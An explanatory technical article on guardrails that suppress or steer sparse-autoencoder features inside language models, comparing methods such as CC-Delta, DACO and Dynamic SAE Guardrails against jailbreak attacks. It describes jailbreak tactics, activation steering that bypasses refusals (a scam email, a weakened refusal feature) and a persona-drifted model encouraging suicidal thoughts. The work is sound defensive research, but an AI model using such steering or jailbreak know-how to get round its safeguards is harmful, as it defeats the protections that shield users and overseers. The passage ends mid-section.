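# Guardrails that suppress harmful features inside a language model, and how well they hold against adversarial users

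## Features inside a language model and how they can be suppressed

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers, called features, that tend to represent concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a mistake in a computer program, or the making of a biological weapon. A feature-suppression guardrail is a safety measure that changes the numbers while the model runs, either weakening features associated with harmful answers or strengthening features that make the model decline to answer.

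Suppressing harmful features is appealing because a user can reword a dangerous request in many ways, but a model that gives a dangerous answer presumably has to represent the dangerous subject at some point, whatever the wording. How far this holds depends on what features are and what happens when someone alters them.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, each vector has 3,072 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer uses each token's vector to compute an update, then adds the update to that vector. The update also draws on earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

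Each layer reads a token's vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. The resulting running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

An activation, written h below, is the vector for one token at one layer. A model's weights are numbers that developers set during training and that stay the same for every input, but the model computes its activations anew each time. Anyone who controls the computer running the model can therefore pause it between layers, read h, alter it, and let the remaining layers continue from the altered version. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations in this way.

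### Why concepts lie along directions

A list of 3,072 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and in such a space it makes sense to speak of directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that a network represents each feature as a direction, and that an activation is roughly a sum:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The hypothesis is also plausible because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

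The individual entries of the residual stream, however, have no special meaning. One could apply any reversible linear transformation to the space, undo it in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model with entirely different entries. So to suppress a concept such as biological weapons, someone must first find the direction that represents it, because no single entry does.

A language model seems to have far more features than dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, the others look slightly active too. This interference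 stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any moment.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the smallest possible case of superposition. Two features share a single dimension in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is independently active with probability p. A simple nonlinear decoder identifies the first feature when h is positive and the second when h is negative. It is wrong only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature is active 1% of the time, this decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each. A purely linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

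Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned such arrangements in training. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

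Because features overlap, suppressing one can change the readings of others. Another of Shi and colleagues' examples has three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If the first feature is pushed down to −1 while nothing else is active, a reading along either of the other two directions gives +0.5, although neither feature is present. Real models have many more dimensions and presumably much smaller overlaps, but the same kind of effect is one reason to expect side effects from a hard push. Elhage and colleagues also found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a network.

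Researchers have not settled how much of this carries over from toy networks to large ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise. Some concepts also seem to need more than one direction. For example, Shi and colleagues describe work that found the days of the week laid out in a circle. Chris Olah, one of the originators of the hypothesis, accepts this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), but argues for keeping the claim that features add together and that scaling one up makes it more intense. A guardrail that pushes along a direction relies on roughly these two properties.

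### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation h into a much longer vector z with one entry per feature. W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number by 0. The second step, the decoder, adds the active features back together to give ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is how active that feature is. What the approximation misses is the reconstruction error:

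e = h − ĥ

Training pulls the SAE two ways. It has to make e small, and it has to do so with few active features. With dᵢ for the i-th column of W_dec, the quantity to minimise, averaged over many activations, is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where λ sets how heavily activity counts against the SAE. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the column, closes a loophole: without it the SAE could shrink every zᵢ, stretch every column to match, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.

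Researchers train the SAE without specifying which concepts it should learn. They work out afterwards what a feature stands for, mostly by reading the texts on which it is most active, and the name they give it is their best guess.

By early 2024 this had worked on small models, but it was unclear whether it would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. A good deal of the variance therefore remained in e, and the team thought the SAEs had probably also missed most of the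 model's features.

### The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a feature does what its name suggests by clamping it, which means setting it to a fixed value during the forward pass regardless of what the model computed. At every token, they split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, added the unchanged error back, and ran the later layers on the result. Clamp values are multiples of the feature's highest observed activity, so "10×" means ten times that maximum. The encoder never outputs a negative value, but a feature can be clamped to one, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

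With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10×, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. An experiment on a feature for code errors was more instructive because the team both amplified and suppressed it. The feature responded to misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. At 3×, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. At −5×, it was given a program with a bug and predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the code correctly.

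The team usually tried multipliers between −10 and 10 and found that interesting effects mostly required going outside a feature's natural range, perhaps because related features are normally active together and clamping changed only one of them. At around ±100×, the model produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever.

Among the millions of features were many related to safety, including ones for biological weapons, security holes in code, deception, flattery and the pursuit of power. Clamping the feature for unsafe code to 5× made the model write a program with a memory bug that an attacker could exploit. Clamping could also make the model more honest. It had falsely agreed to "forget" a word, but with a feature for inner conflict clamped to 2×, it said that it could not. Claude normally declined to write an email requesting money, but it wrote a scam email when the team clamped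 the scam-email feature to 10×. Templeton and colleagues say that steering can circumvent a model's safeguards. Someone with the access a developer needs to install this kind of guardrail could also use it to amplify harmful features.

When the model in the study refused to explain how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general feature for harm, active on texts about drugs, theft, slurs and violence. Refusals may therefore depend partly on the model representing the request as harmful. A guardrail that suppresses every feature with "harm" in its label could weaken the refusals it was meant to support.

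Templeton and colleagues propose the guardrail near the end of the paper, in a list of questions for future work. They ask which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Research might one day support the claim, for example, that suppressing certain features "provides high assurance" that the model will not give such help. They had not tested this.

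They did not think discovering such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. A model trained on a wide range of text will represent lies and weapons, and knowing about lies is different from telling them. They wrote that their work did not show any feature to be "*actually* useful for safety", only that many seemed plausible candidates. They also warned that a feature's effect on behaviour might differ from what its activity on text suggests.

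Looking back in 2026, Shi and colleagues grade the evidence similarly. The clamps show that the individual features tested had causal effects. But the examples are selected successes with hand-tuned strengths, and nobody measured how well the features would do at a safety task. A striking number of the safety demonstrations also turned a harmful feature up. This shows that the feature can produce a behaviour, but a guardrail that suppresses the feature depends on the behaviour needing it.

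### Three forms of guardrail

Later work has turned the proposal into three kinds of intervention, the most direct of which suppresses harmful features. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model begin its answer to a harmful prompt, identifies the SAE features that most support that beginning, and sets them to zero while the model answers again.

A guardrail can instead raise the activation of refusal features and leave the harmful ones alone. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, recorded which features were active while Phi-3 Mini refused a single dangerous request, tested them, and chose one. With that feature clamped to 12 (the raw activation value, not a multiple of its maximum), the model refused 96% of the unsafe prompts in a test set called Wild Guard, up from 58%, but it also became worse at unrelated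 tasks. O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature "mediates" refusal if changing it reliably changes how often the model refuses. A feature that meets this definition may also affect other behavior, and other features may produce refusals as well.

Researchers can also suppress refusal features, which weakens a model's refusals. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48% when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions, and rose to 93% when they suppressed a single refusal feature.

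Ding and colleagues combine both forms because they argue that neither is enough alone. A push towards refusal may be too weak if the features behind a harmful answer stay active. If a guardrail only removes those features, the model may produce broken text instead of a clear refusal.

The remaining form keeps the model's activity along one general direction within its normal range, so it needs no list of harmful topics. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean over all the characters from the model's mean activation in its ordinary role. The resulting direction measures how far the model is behaving as the helpful assistant its developers intended. Long conversations with a distressed user, or about the model's own nature, tended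 to move the model away from the assistant end of this direction. In one simulated conversation, a model that had drifted in this way encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues use a method called capping, in which the guardrail raises the activation's component along the direction to a set limit when it falls below that limit, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They report fewer harmful responses without a loss of ability. They set the limit at the 25th percentile of a calibration sample, so what counts as normal depends on that sample. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set on English text do not carry over to other languages.

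### Filtering and retraining

Most existing defences either filter text or retrain the model. A filter blocks prompts or replies that look dangerous, without changing the model's computation. Retraining changes the weights, so the model behaves differently from then on. All three forms of guardrail instead alter activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged, so a developer can adjust a guardrail, confine it to certain prompts or remove it without retraining the model.

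O'Brien and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a method that acts on behaviour directly. Refusals that come from training often fail on prompts unlike those in the training data, and neither training nor filters can realistically anticipate every attack. A direct method might not need to know the attack in advance, but their results are mixed. They compared clamping the feature with a written instruction telling the model to consider safety before it answers. An attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns succeeded slightly less often on average with the instruction (29%) than with the clamp (33%). On the single prompts of Wild Guard, the clamp did much better, with 96% refusals against 70% for the instruction.

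Shi and colleagues describe a steering benchmark that scored methods from 0 to 2 on how well they could bring a chosen concept into a model's text without spoiling the text. Prompting scored 0.894 and SAE features scored 0.165. Later researchers got much better results from SAE features by choosing them better, but still fell short of prompting. None of these tests included an adversary. Because a written instruction is text in the model's input, a hostile user can try to persuade the model to ignore it. A prompt can't change the value of a clamped feature, though it may still lead the model to a harmful answer through other features.

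### Terms for attacks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. It may put the request inside a story or a job description, assign the model a character to play, or spread the request over several innocent-looking turns.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer from the model. It depends on who judges the answers and how many attempts the attacker gets, so two rates are comparable only when these match.

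An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, as an ordinary customer does. One with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights and activations. The scam-email experiment needed more than black-box access because the team had to change activations inside the model.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in place. A defence can look stronger than it is when it is tested with an attack designed to beat something else. O'Brien and colleagues reused an existing multi-turn attack called Crescendo, which succeeded 56% of the time against the unprotected model and 33% of the time with the refusal feature clamped to 12. These figures don't measure how well the clamp would hold against an attacker who knew about it.

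## Choosing which features to suppress

O'Brien and colleagues chose their refusal feature from those active during a single refusal. An SAE for a small open model typically has between 16,000 and 131,000 features, too many to test by hand, so a builder needs a rule for picking candidates. Under most rules, the builder runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they are dangerous, and picks the features whose activity differs between the sets.

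### Counting how often features fire

The simplest rule is to count. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, lose their knowledge of biological weapons. Their forget set, the texts whose knowledge the model should lose, dealt with biological weapons. Their retain set, on which the model should stay unchanged, came from Wikipedia. The rule has three steps:

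1. For each feature, compute the share of tokens on which it fires in each set.
2. Discard every feature that fires on more than about 1% of the tokens in the retain set.
3. Sort the remaining features by how often they fire on the forget set, and take the top few.

While the model runs, the guardrail clamps each chosen feature to a fixed negative value on every token where that feature is active, and leaves it unchanged on other tokens.

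This method takes little compute and needs no examples of attacks or harmful answers, but it depends heavily on the retain set. Wikipedia covers so many subjects that a feature for ordinary biology may fire rarely across it and remain after the second step. One feature that Farrell and colleagues studied closely fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, which is general biology rather than weapons knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used the same rule with a biology retain set and a much stricter threshold, such as 0.01% of tokens.

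Farrell and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used only questions that a model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four answers, which left 172 of 1,273 for Gemma 2B. They first clamped the natural-selection feature on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to 0, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. At around −20, it chose a wrong answer with the same confidence. The negative clamp worked in 19 of the 24 orders. Clamping randomly chosen other features that were active on the same question either had no effect or caused large side effects.

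Farrell and colleagues then clamped several features at once in Gemma 2 2B. Clamping ten features harmed the model's prediction of web text less than clamping 20 or 50. Clamping removed about as much hazardous knowledge as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a method that retrains the model. It did less harm to the prediction of web text, but made the model worse at unrelated questions. The team concluded that either SAE training or the method of intervening would have to change a great deal before the approach could succeed. Their 2024 experiments covered two small models and did not include an attacker.

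In another experiment, they kept the chosen features as triggers, but each time one fired, they pushed the activation along a random feature's direction instead. This removed much less knowledge than the original method in Gemma 2 2B, but worked just as well in Gemma 2B. The chosen features in Gemma 2B may have been useful mainly because they fired at the right moments, when almost any large push would have disrupted the answer.

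Farrell and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated contribution to an answer. Let m be the model's score for the correct answer minus the average score for the wrong ones. The estimate for feature i on one token is

attributionᵢ = zᵢ (dᵢ · ∇ₕm)

where zᵢ is the feature's activity, dᵢ its direction, and ∇ₕm the direction in which a small change to the activation h would raise m fastest. For each question, they took the 20 features with the highest attribution and clamped each one to −20 to see whether the answer changed. They then removed features that broke unrelated answers. In Gemma 2B, this led to slightly fewer side effects than counting did. It can, however, pick features that matter only for the particular questions used, and the team left open which approach was better.

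Some later work still chooses features by counting how often they fire. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, adopted Farrell and colleagues' procedure as its test of unlearning, and *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) filters features by how often they fire on positive and negative samples. Dynamic SAE Guardrails, another unlearning method, ranks features by Fisher information instead of plain counts.

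### Comparing a request with its jailbroken version

Counting finds features for a topic, but a jailbreak poses a different problem, because the model would often refuse the same request if the user simply asked. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the features that a jailbreak changes, using a method they call Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta).

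The method starts with pairs of prompts. One is a harmful request on its own, and the other is the same request, word for word, inside a jailbreak template that might assign the model a villainous character. The request's tokens are the same in both prompts, but their activations differ because each one also reflects the text before it. CC-Delta compares only these matched tokens and ignores the rest of the template. For pair i, it computes

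d⁽ⁱ⁾ = (average z over the request alone) − (average z over the same tokens in the jailbreak)

Here z is the SAE's list of feature activities, so d⁽ⁱ⁾ has one entry per feature. A positive entry means the template lowered that feature's activity.

CC-Delta next separates consistent changes from noise. It drops any feature that changes in more than 95% of pairs, since such a feature probably reflects the style of the templates. It then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each remaining feature. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. It ignores zeros and does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve, so the test suits features that are mostly inactive.

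With 65,000 features, a test that wrongly passes 5% of irrelevant ones could let through more than 3,000 by chance. CC-Delta therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the test stricter so that only about 5% of the features that pass should be false discoveries. It then ranks the survivors by their standardised median shift:

R = |median of the differences| / (standard deviation of the differences + ε)

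The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The median is taken over all pairs, so a feature that changes in fewer than half of them scores zero. The builder picks the n highest-scoring features, and the guardrail shifts each one by its average difference times a chosen strength.

Assogba and colleagues took 808 harmful requests from two public collections and used half to select features and half for testing. For selection, they combined 404 requests with five attack templates, which gave 2,020 training pairs. For testing, they combined the other 404 with twelve attacks, which gave 4,848 pairs. The twelve attacks were the same five templates, a sixth template they had held back, and six attacks that rewrite the request itself. They tested a thirteenth attack, called PAIR, separately. They used public SAEs that other researchers had trained for general interpretability.

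The table shows each model's safety and utility, out of 100. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as scored by two automated judges. Utility averages a knowledge test, an instruction-following test and a rating of fluency. "Dense steering" is Contrastive Activation Addition, which computes a similar average shift on the ordinary activations, without an SAE. For CC-Delta and dense steering, the table gives the safest setting that lowers none of the three utility measures by more than 10 points. The self-reminder is a written instruction to behave responsibly. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both retrain the model. Circuit breakers push its representations of harmful content away from their original form, while latent adversarial training teaches it to behave safely even when an adversary disturbs its activations.

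| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
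| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

CC-Delta helped every model, but at this setting its advantage over other methods varied. It performed about as well as dense steering on Gemma 2 9B and much better on Qwen. On Llama, the self-reminder was safer than CC-Delta and reduced utility less, while circuit breakers matched CC-Delta's safety with no loss of utility. On the other models, circuit breakers nearly destroyed fluency. Latent adversarial training beat CC-Delta on both safety and utility on Qwen; on the other models, it improved safety much more but also reduced utility more. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which both retrain the model, also used about twice as much data as CC-Delta.

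With no limit on the loss of utility, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on all four models, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20. The models could no longer write readable text, so they couldn't give usable instructions for a weapon. At gentler settings, the models mainly got worse at following instructions and mostly kept their general knowledge.

The evidence for CC-Delta is stronger on attacks that were not used in selection. It balanced safety and utility better than dense steering on all four models, even against attacks that rewrite the whole request. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt up to twenty times, using the target model's replies. Without a defence, safety under PAIR was between 17 and 22. When a loss of up to 25 points on any utility measure was allowed, CC-Delta raised safety to between 34 and 68, compared with 18 to 48 for dense steering. With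 a limit of 10 points, CC-Delta reached only 25 to 36. Although PAIR adapts to the model's replies, it was not designed to exploit CC-Delta.

Assogba and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation filter. When it screened prompts, its safety scores on the twelve main attacks were 79 to 84, higher than CC-Delta's on every model in the table. They gave the filter the same utility score as the undefended model, so the comparison doesn't account for any harmless prompts it would block. Against PAIR, the filter scored only 36 to 43, depending on the model and on whether it screened prompts or replies. CC-Delta with the 25-point limit scored higher on three of the four models.

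Effective protection usually took tens to hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts at SAE steering gave disappointing results partly because they used only a few features. Another possible reason is that an SAE can spread a concept over several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding features similar to the selected ones improves steering.

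Assogba and colleagues removed parts of the selection method one at a time on Llama to see which mattered. The balance of safety and utility worsened when they compared whole prompts instead of matched tokens, and when they replaced the statistical filter with a ranking of features by the size of their average change. With neither token matching nor the filter, the model became safe but nearly useless. Token matching did not help dense steering. In a separate test with 13 SAEs, neither the number of active features nor the reconstruction error reliably predicted how well the guardrail would work, so these standard measures are a poor guide to choosing an SAE.

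### Paired prompts without a statistical test

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, use a simpler comparison. They write pairs of prompts in which one prompt calls for the desired behaviour and the other for its opposite, and record the SAE features on the last token of each. They then form two groups:

I₊ = features whose average activity is above 0 on the desired prompts and exactly 0 on the opposite ones

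I₋ = features whose average activity is above 0 on the opposite prompts and exactly 0 on the desired ones

The guardrail strengthens the features listed in I₊ and sets those listed in I₋ to zero. Both lists are easy to inspect.

He et al. describe the chosen features as consistently active on one side, but the formulas require less. Since activations are never negative, a feature belongs to I₊ if it fires on a single desired prompt and no opposite prompt, but not if it fires on every desired prompt and just one opposite prompt. With few pairs, the rule may include features that fired by chance, and with many it may exclude useful ones. CC-Delta's statistical test handles such exceptions better.

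On 200 harmful requests, He and colleagues' method raised the refusal rate of Gemma 2 2B from 94% to 100%, while dense steering reached 99%. The requests contained no jailbreaks, and the model already refused nearly all of them, so the test is weak evidence of resistance to attack. The results on writing quality are more informative. Averaged over the tests, the model made 0.78 grammatical errors per hundred tokens without steering, 0.95 with the method and 1.18 with dense steering. The method also raised the model's scores for truthfulness and for avoiding stereotypes a little more than dense steering did.

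### Starting from a list of concepts

The methods so far start with an SAE and look for relevant features in it. *DACO*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues, starts with the concepts instead, and is for models that accept images as well as text. They took about 15,000 words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and found captioned images that illustrate each one, more than 400,000 in all.

A good example has to match the concept in both its caption and its image. Averaging the two similarities can hide a mismatch: 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5. Luo and colleagues use a distance that depends on the product of the two instead:

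distance = √(−ln(image similarity × caption similarity))

The mismatched example scores about 1.55 and the balanced one 1.18, so the balanced one ranks as closer. A concept's direction is the model's average activation on matching examples minus its average on unrelated ones. A stronger model then labels each concept as desirable or undesirable.

They use these directions as the starting point for training an SAE. They then label an SAE feature undesirable if its direction is close to the average undesirable direction, and desirable if it is close to the average desirable one, so nobody has to read through thousands of features. The guardrail cancels the activity of the undesirable features and boosts the desirable ones.

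On the jailbreak collection JailBreakV-28K, as judged by a separate safety model, DACO raised safety from 0.54 to 0.84 on Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.20 to 0.80 on LLaVA 1.6 and from 0.65 to 0.97 on InternVL 3.5. Scores on a general image-and-text test fell by 1.5 to 4.3 points out of 100. Luo and colleagues also tried steering with the concept directions alone, without an SAE. This raised safety less and added 49% to the time per token, compared with 15% for DACO. The averages are crude, though, because a single "undesirable" direction has to represent weapons, fraud and cruelty, and a feature for one narrow danger could lie far from it.

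### Using neurons instead

A builder may not need an SAE. Each layer contains neurons, units to which the model applies a nonlinear function one by one. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing which parts of a model produce an answer. Using neurons would avoid both training an SAE and its reconstruction error. But Arora and colleagues did not build a defence, so it is still unknown whether neurons would make good targets for a guardrail.

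### Labels can mislead

A feature's label usually describes what triggers the feature, which may not match what the feature does to the model's output. Searching the labels for "weapon" or "fraud" is therefore not a reliable substitute for using the statistics.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track what the model is reading, from output features, which affect what it writes. One input feature in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary", rather than write about primary things, as the feature's label might suggest. Amplifying an output feature for hair by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

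To find output features, Arad and colleagues first estimate which 20 tokens a feature would promote if its direction reached the model's output unchanged. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. With p for its probability, r for its rank and |V| for the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

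The feature's output score is the rise in P that the amplification causes. This needs only one extra forward pass per feature.

Few features scored high as both input and output features. Input features dominated the first half of the model's layers, and output features dominated the last third. On the steering benchmark where prompting beat SAE features, removing features with low output scores raised the SAE result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Prompting scored about 1.07. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the benchmark's original SAE scores, which were lower than their own unfiltered results.

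The output score is useful for checking a guardrail's features, but requiring a high score is questionable. Features that promote particular words tend to score higher, and a harmful plan has no characteristic word. Features in the middle layers also scored low as both input and output features, yet Assogba and colleagues obtained their results in those layers.

Features with similar labels can have different effects when suppressed. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that both seemed to represent green. When researchers suppressed one, the model said that grass was red. Suppressing the other didn't change that answer, but made the model give the numerical colour code for blue when asked for green's. The two features influenced different features in later layers. Information about those later features modestly improved Claude Opus 4.7's predictions of which of several similar features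 would change an answer. Over ten groups of features, its score improved from 0.46 to 0.36, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

The features that CC-Delta selects are another reason not to choose features by label. On Llama, the top-ranked feature had a fairly relevant label about freedom of speech and assembly, but others in the top 25 had labels about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code. The jailbreak templates lowered the activations of all 25, and only six still fired on any request inside a template. Assogba and colleagues therefore suggest that jailbreaks often work by switching off features that are active when the model processes the plain request. If so, CC-Delta protects Llama largely by restoring features, whereas the usual approach is to suppress harmful ones. Some of these features may also respond to the request's position in the prompt, since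 a template often moves the request further from the start.

### Features that match but have no effect

A feature can point in exactly the right direction and still be useless to a guardrail. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied this in a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. Bal trained SAEs on the network and paired each known feature with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. A match usually counts as good if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90, where 1 means the directions are the same. Bal then tested whether the SAE feature fired when the known feature was present, and what happened when it was removed.

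In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired, so removing them did nothing. Bal calls such features causally inert. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 (9%) were inert, and both matched almost perfectly in direction. Bal's abstract presents the 77% as a share of the features that met the 0.90 standard, but according to the body of the paper, only one of the 17 inert features met it. When Bal retrained the SAEs in a more controlled way and counted only matches that met the standard, 3 of 18 were inert in the degraded SAE and again 2 of 22 in the well-trained one.

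The perfect but inert matches came from pairs of features that share one dimension in opposite directions, as in the superposition example h = f₁ − f₂. The SAE learned one feature for the shared dimension. Because an SAE feature can't have negative activity, it fired for one member of the pair and never for the other, and better training doesn't fix this. When Bal forced the SAE feature to a negative value, however, the missing member appeared strongly and almost nothing else changed. A guardrail that acts only when a feature fires would therefore never act on such a concept, while one that always pushes along the direction could still affect it.

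Bal also compared 83 concepts with the features of a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Only seven concepts had a match, even at a looser standard of 0.5, and one of those matches was inert. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These numbers are too small to give a rate for modern models, but they are a reason to distrust methods that choose features by direction alone. Luo and colleagues label their SAE features this way, although DACO's overall results imply that many of the features work.

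A builder can catch many of these failures before deployment. The easiest check is to run the model on varied texts that contain the concept and count how often the chosen feature fires. If it never fires, clamping it only when it fires will achieve nothing. The next check is to suppress the feature and see whether the harmful behaviour changes much more than unrelated behaviour does, then repeat the test with randomly chosen features for comparison. If the guardrail will push the feature up or down even when it isn't firing, the builder has to test that push separately and in the correct direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) explores whether one can predict a feature's side effects before steering with it, which could shorten the list of candidates to test.

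The test prompts should include attacks that were not used to choose the features, as in Assogba and colleagues' tests. Bal also recommends repeating the checks after retraining the SAE, because a feature that worked in one version may have no effect in the next.

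## Deciding when the guardrail should act

After choosing the features, a builder must decide when to change them. The simplest guardrail acts on every token of every input. O'Brien and colleagues' refusal clamp works this way, which probably explains much of the harm it did to unrelated tasks. A more selective guardrail acts only on tokens where a chosen feature fires, as in Farrell and colleagues' static clamping. The most selective guardrail uses a gate, which tests the whole input first, and changes the features only if the gate classifies the input as harmful.

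Acting on single tokens still affects a lot of harmless text. Farrell and colleagues allow a feature to fire on up to 1% of retain-set tokens. If a feature at that limit fired at random, it would fire at least once in 63% of harmless 100-token passages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real firings cluster together, which lowers this figure, but using 20 features raises the chance that at least one fires. Text about a dangerous subject should make the features fire on many tokens, so a gate can use the number of firings to help distinguish it from harmless text.

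### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) built such a gate, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*. DSG combines a score for choosing features, a test of the input, and a clamp.

The score comes from Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of some data depends on a parameter. Here the parameters are the numbers that make up a feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. If the reconstruction errors follow a bell curve with variance σ² in each of the activation's d dimensions, the Fisher information for feature j is

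(d/σ²) × average of zⱼ²

where zⱼ is the feature's activity. Since d and σ are the same for every feature, only the average squared activity matters. DSG computes it on both sets of texts:

forget score = average of zⱼ² over the forget set

retain score = average of zⱼ² over the retain set

It keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratio of forget score to retain score, then takes the 20 with the highest forget scores. Squaring activations, rather than counting how often a feature fires, gives weight to features that fire rarely but strongly. A feature that reaches 10 on 1% of tokens has an average square of 1, while one that reaches 1 on half of all tokens has an average square of only 0.5, even though it fires 50 times as often.

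Muhamed and colleagues also argue that a feature's average squared activation indicates how much the model's output would change if the feature were set to zero. Under their assumptions, the two are proportional, but by a factor that differs between features. This factor cancels in the ratio but remains in the forget score, so the last step could favour a very active feature that has little effect on the output.

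To test an input x, DSG computes the share of its tokens that activate a selected feature:

ρ(x) = (tokens on which at least one selected feature fires) / (all tokens in x)

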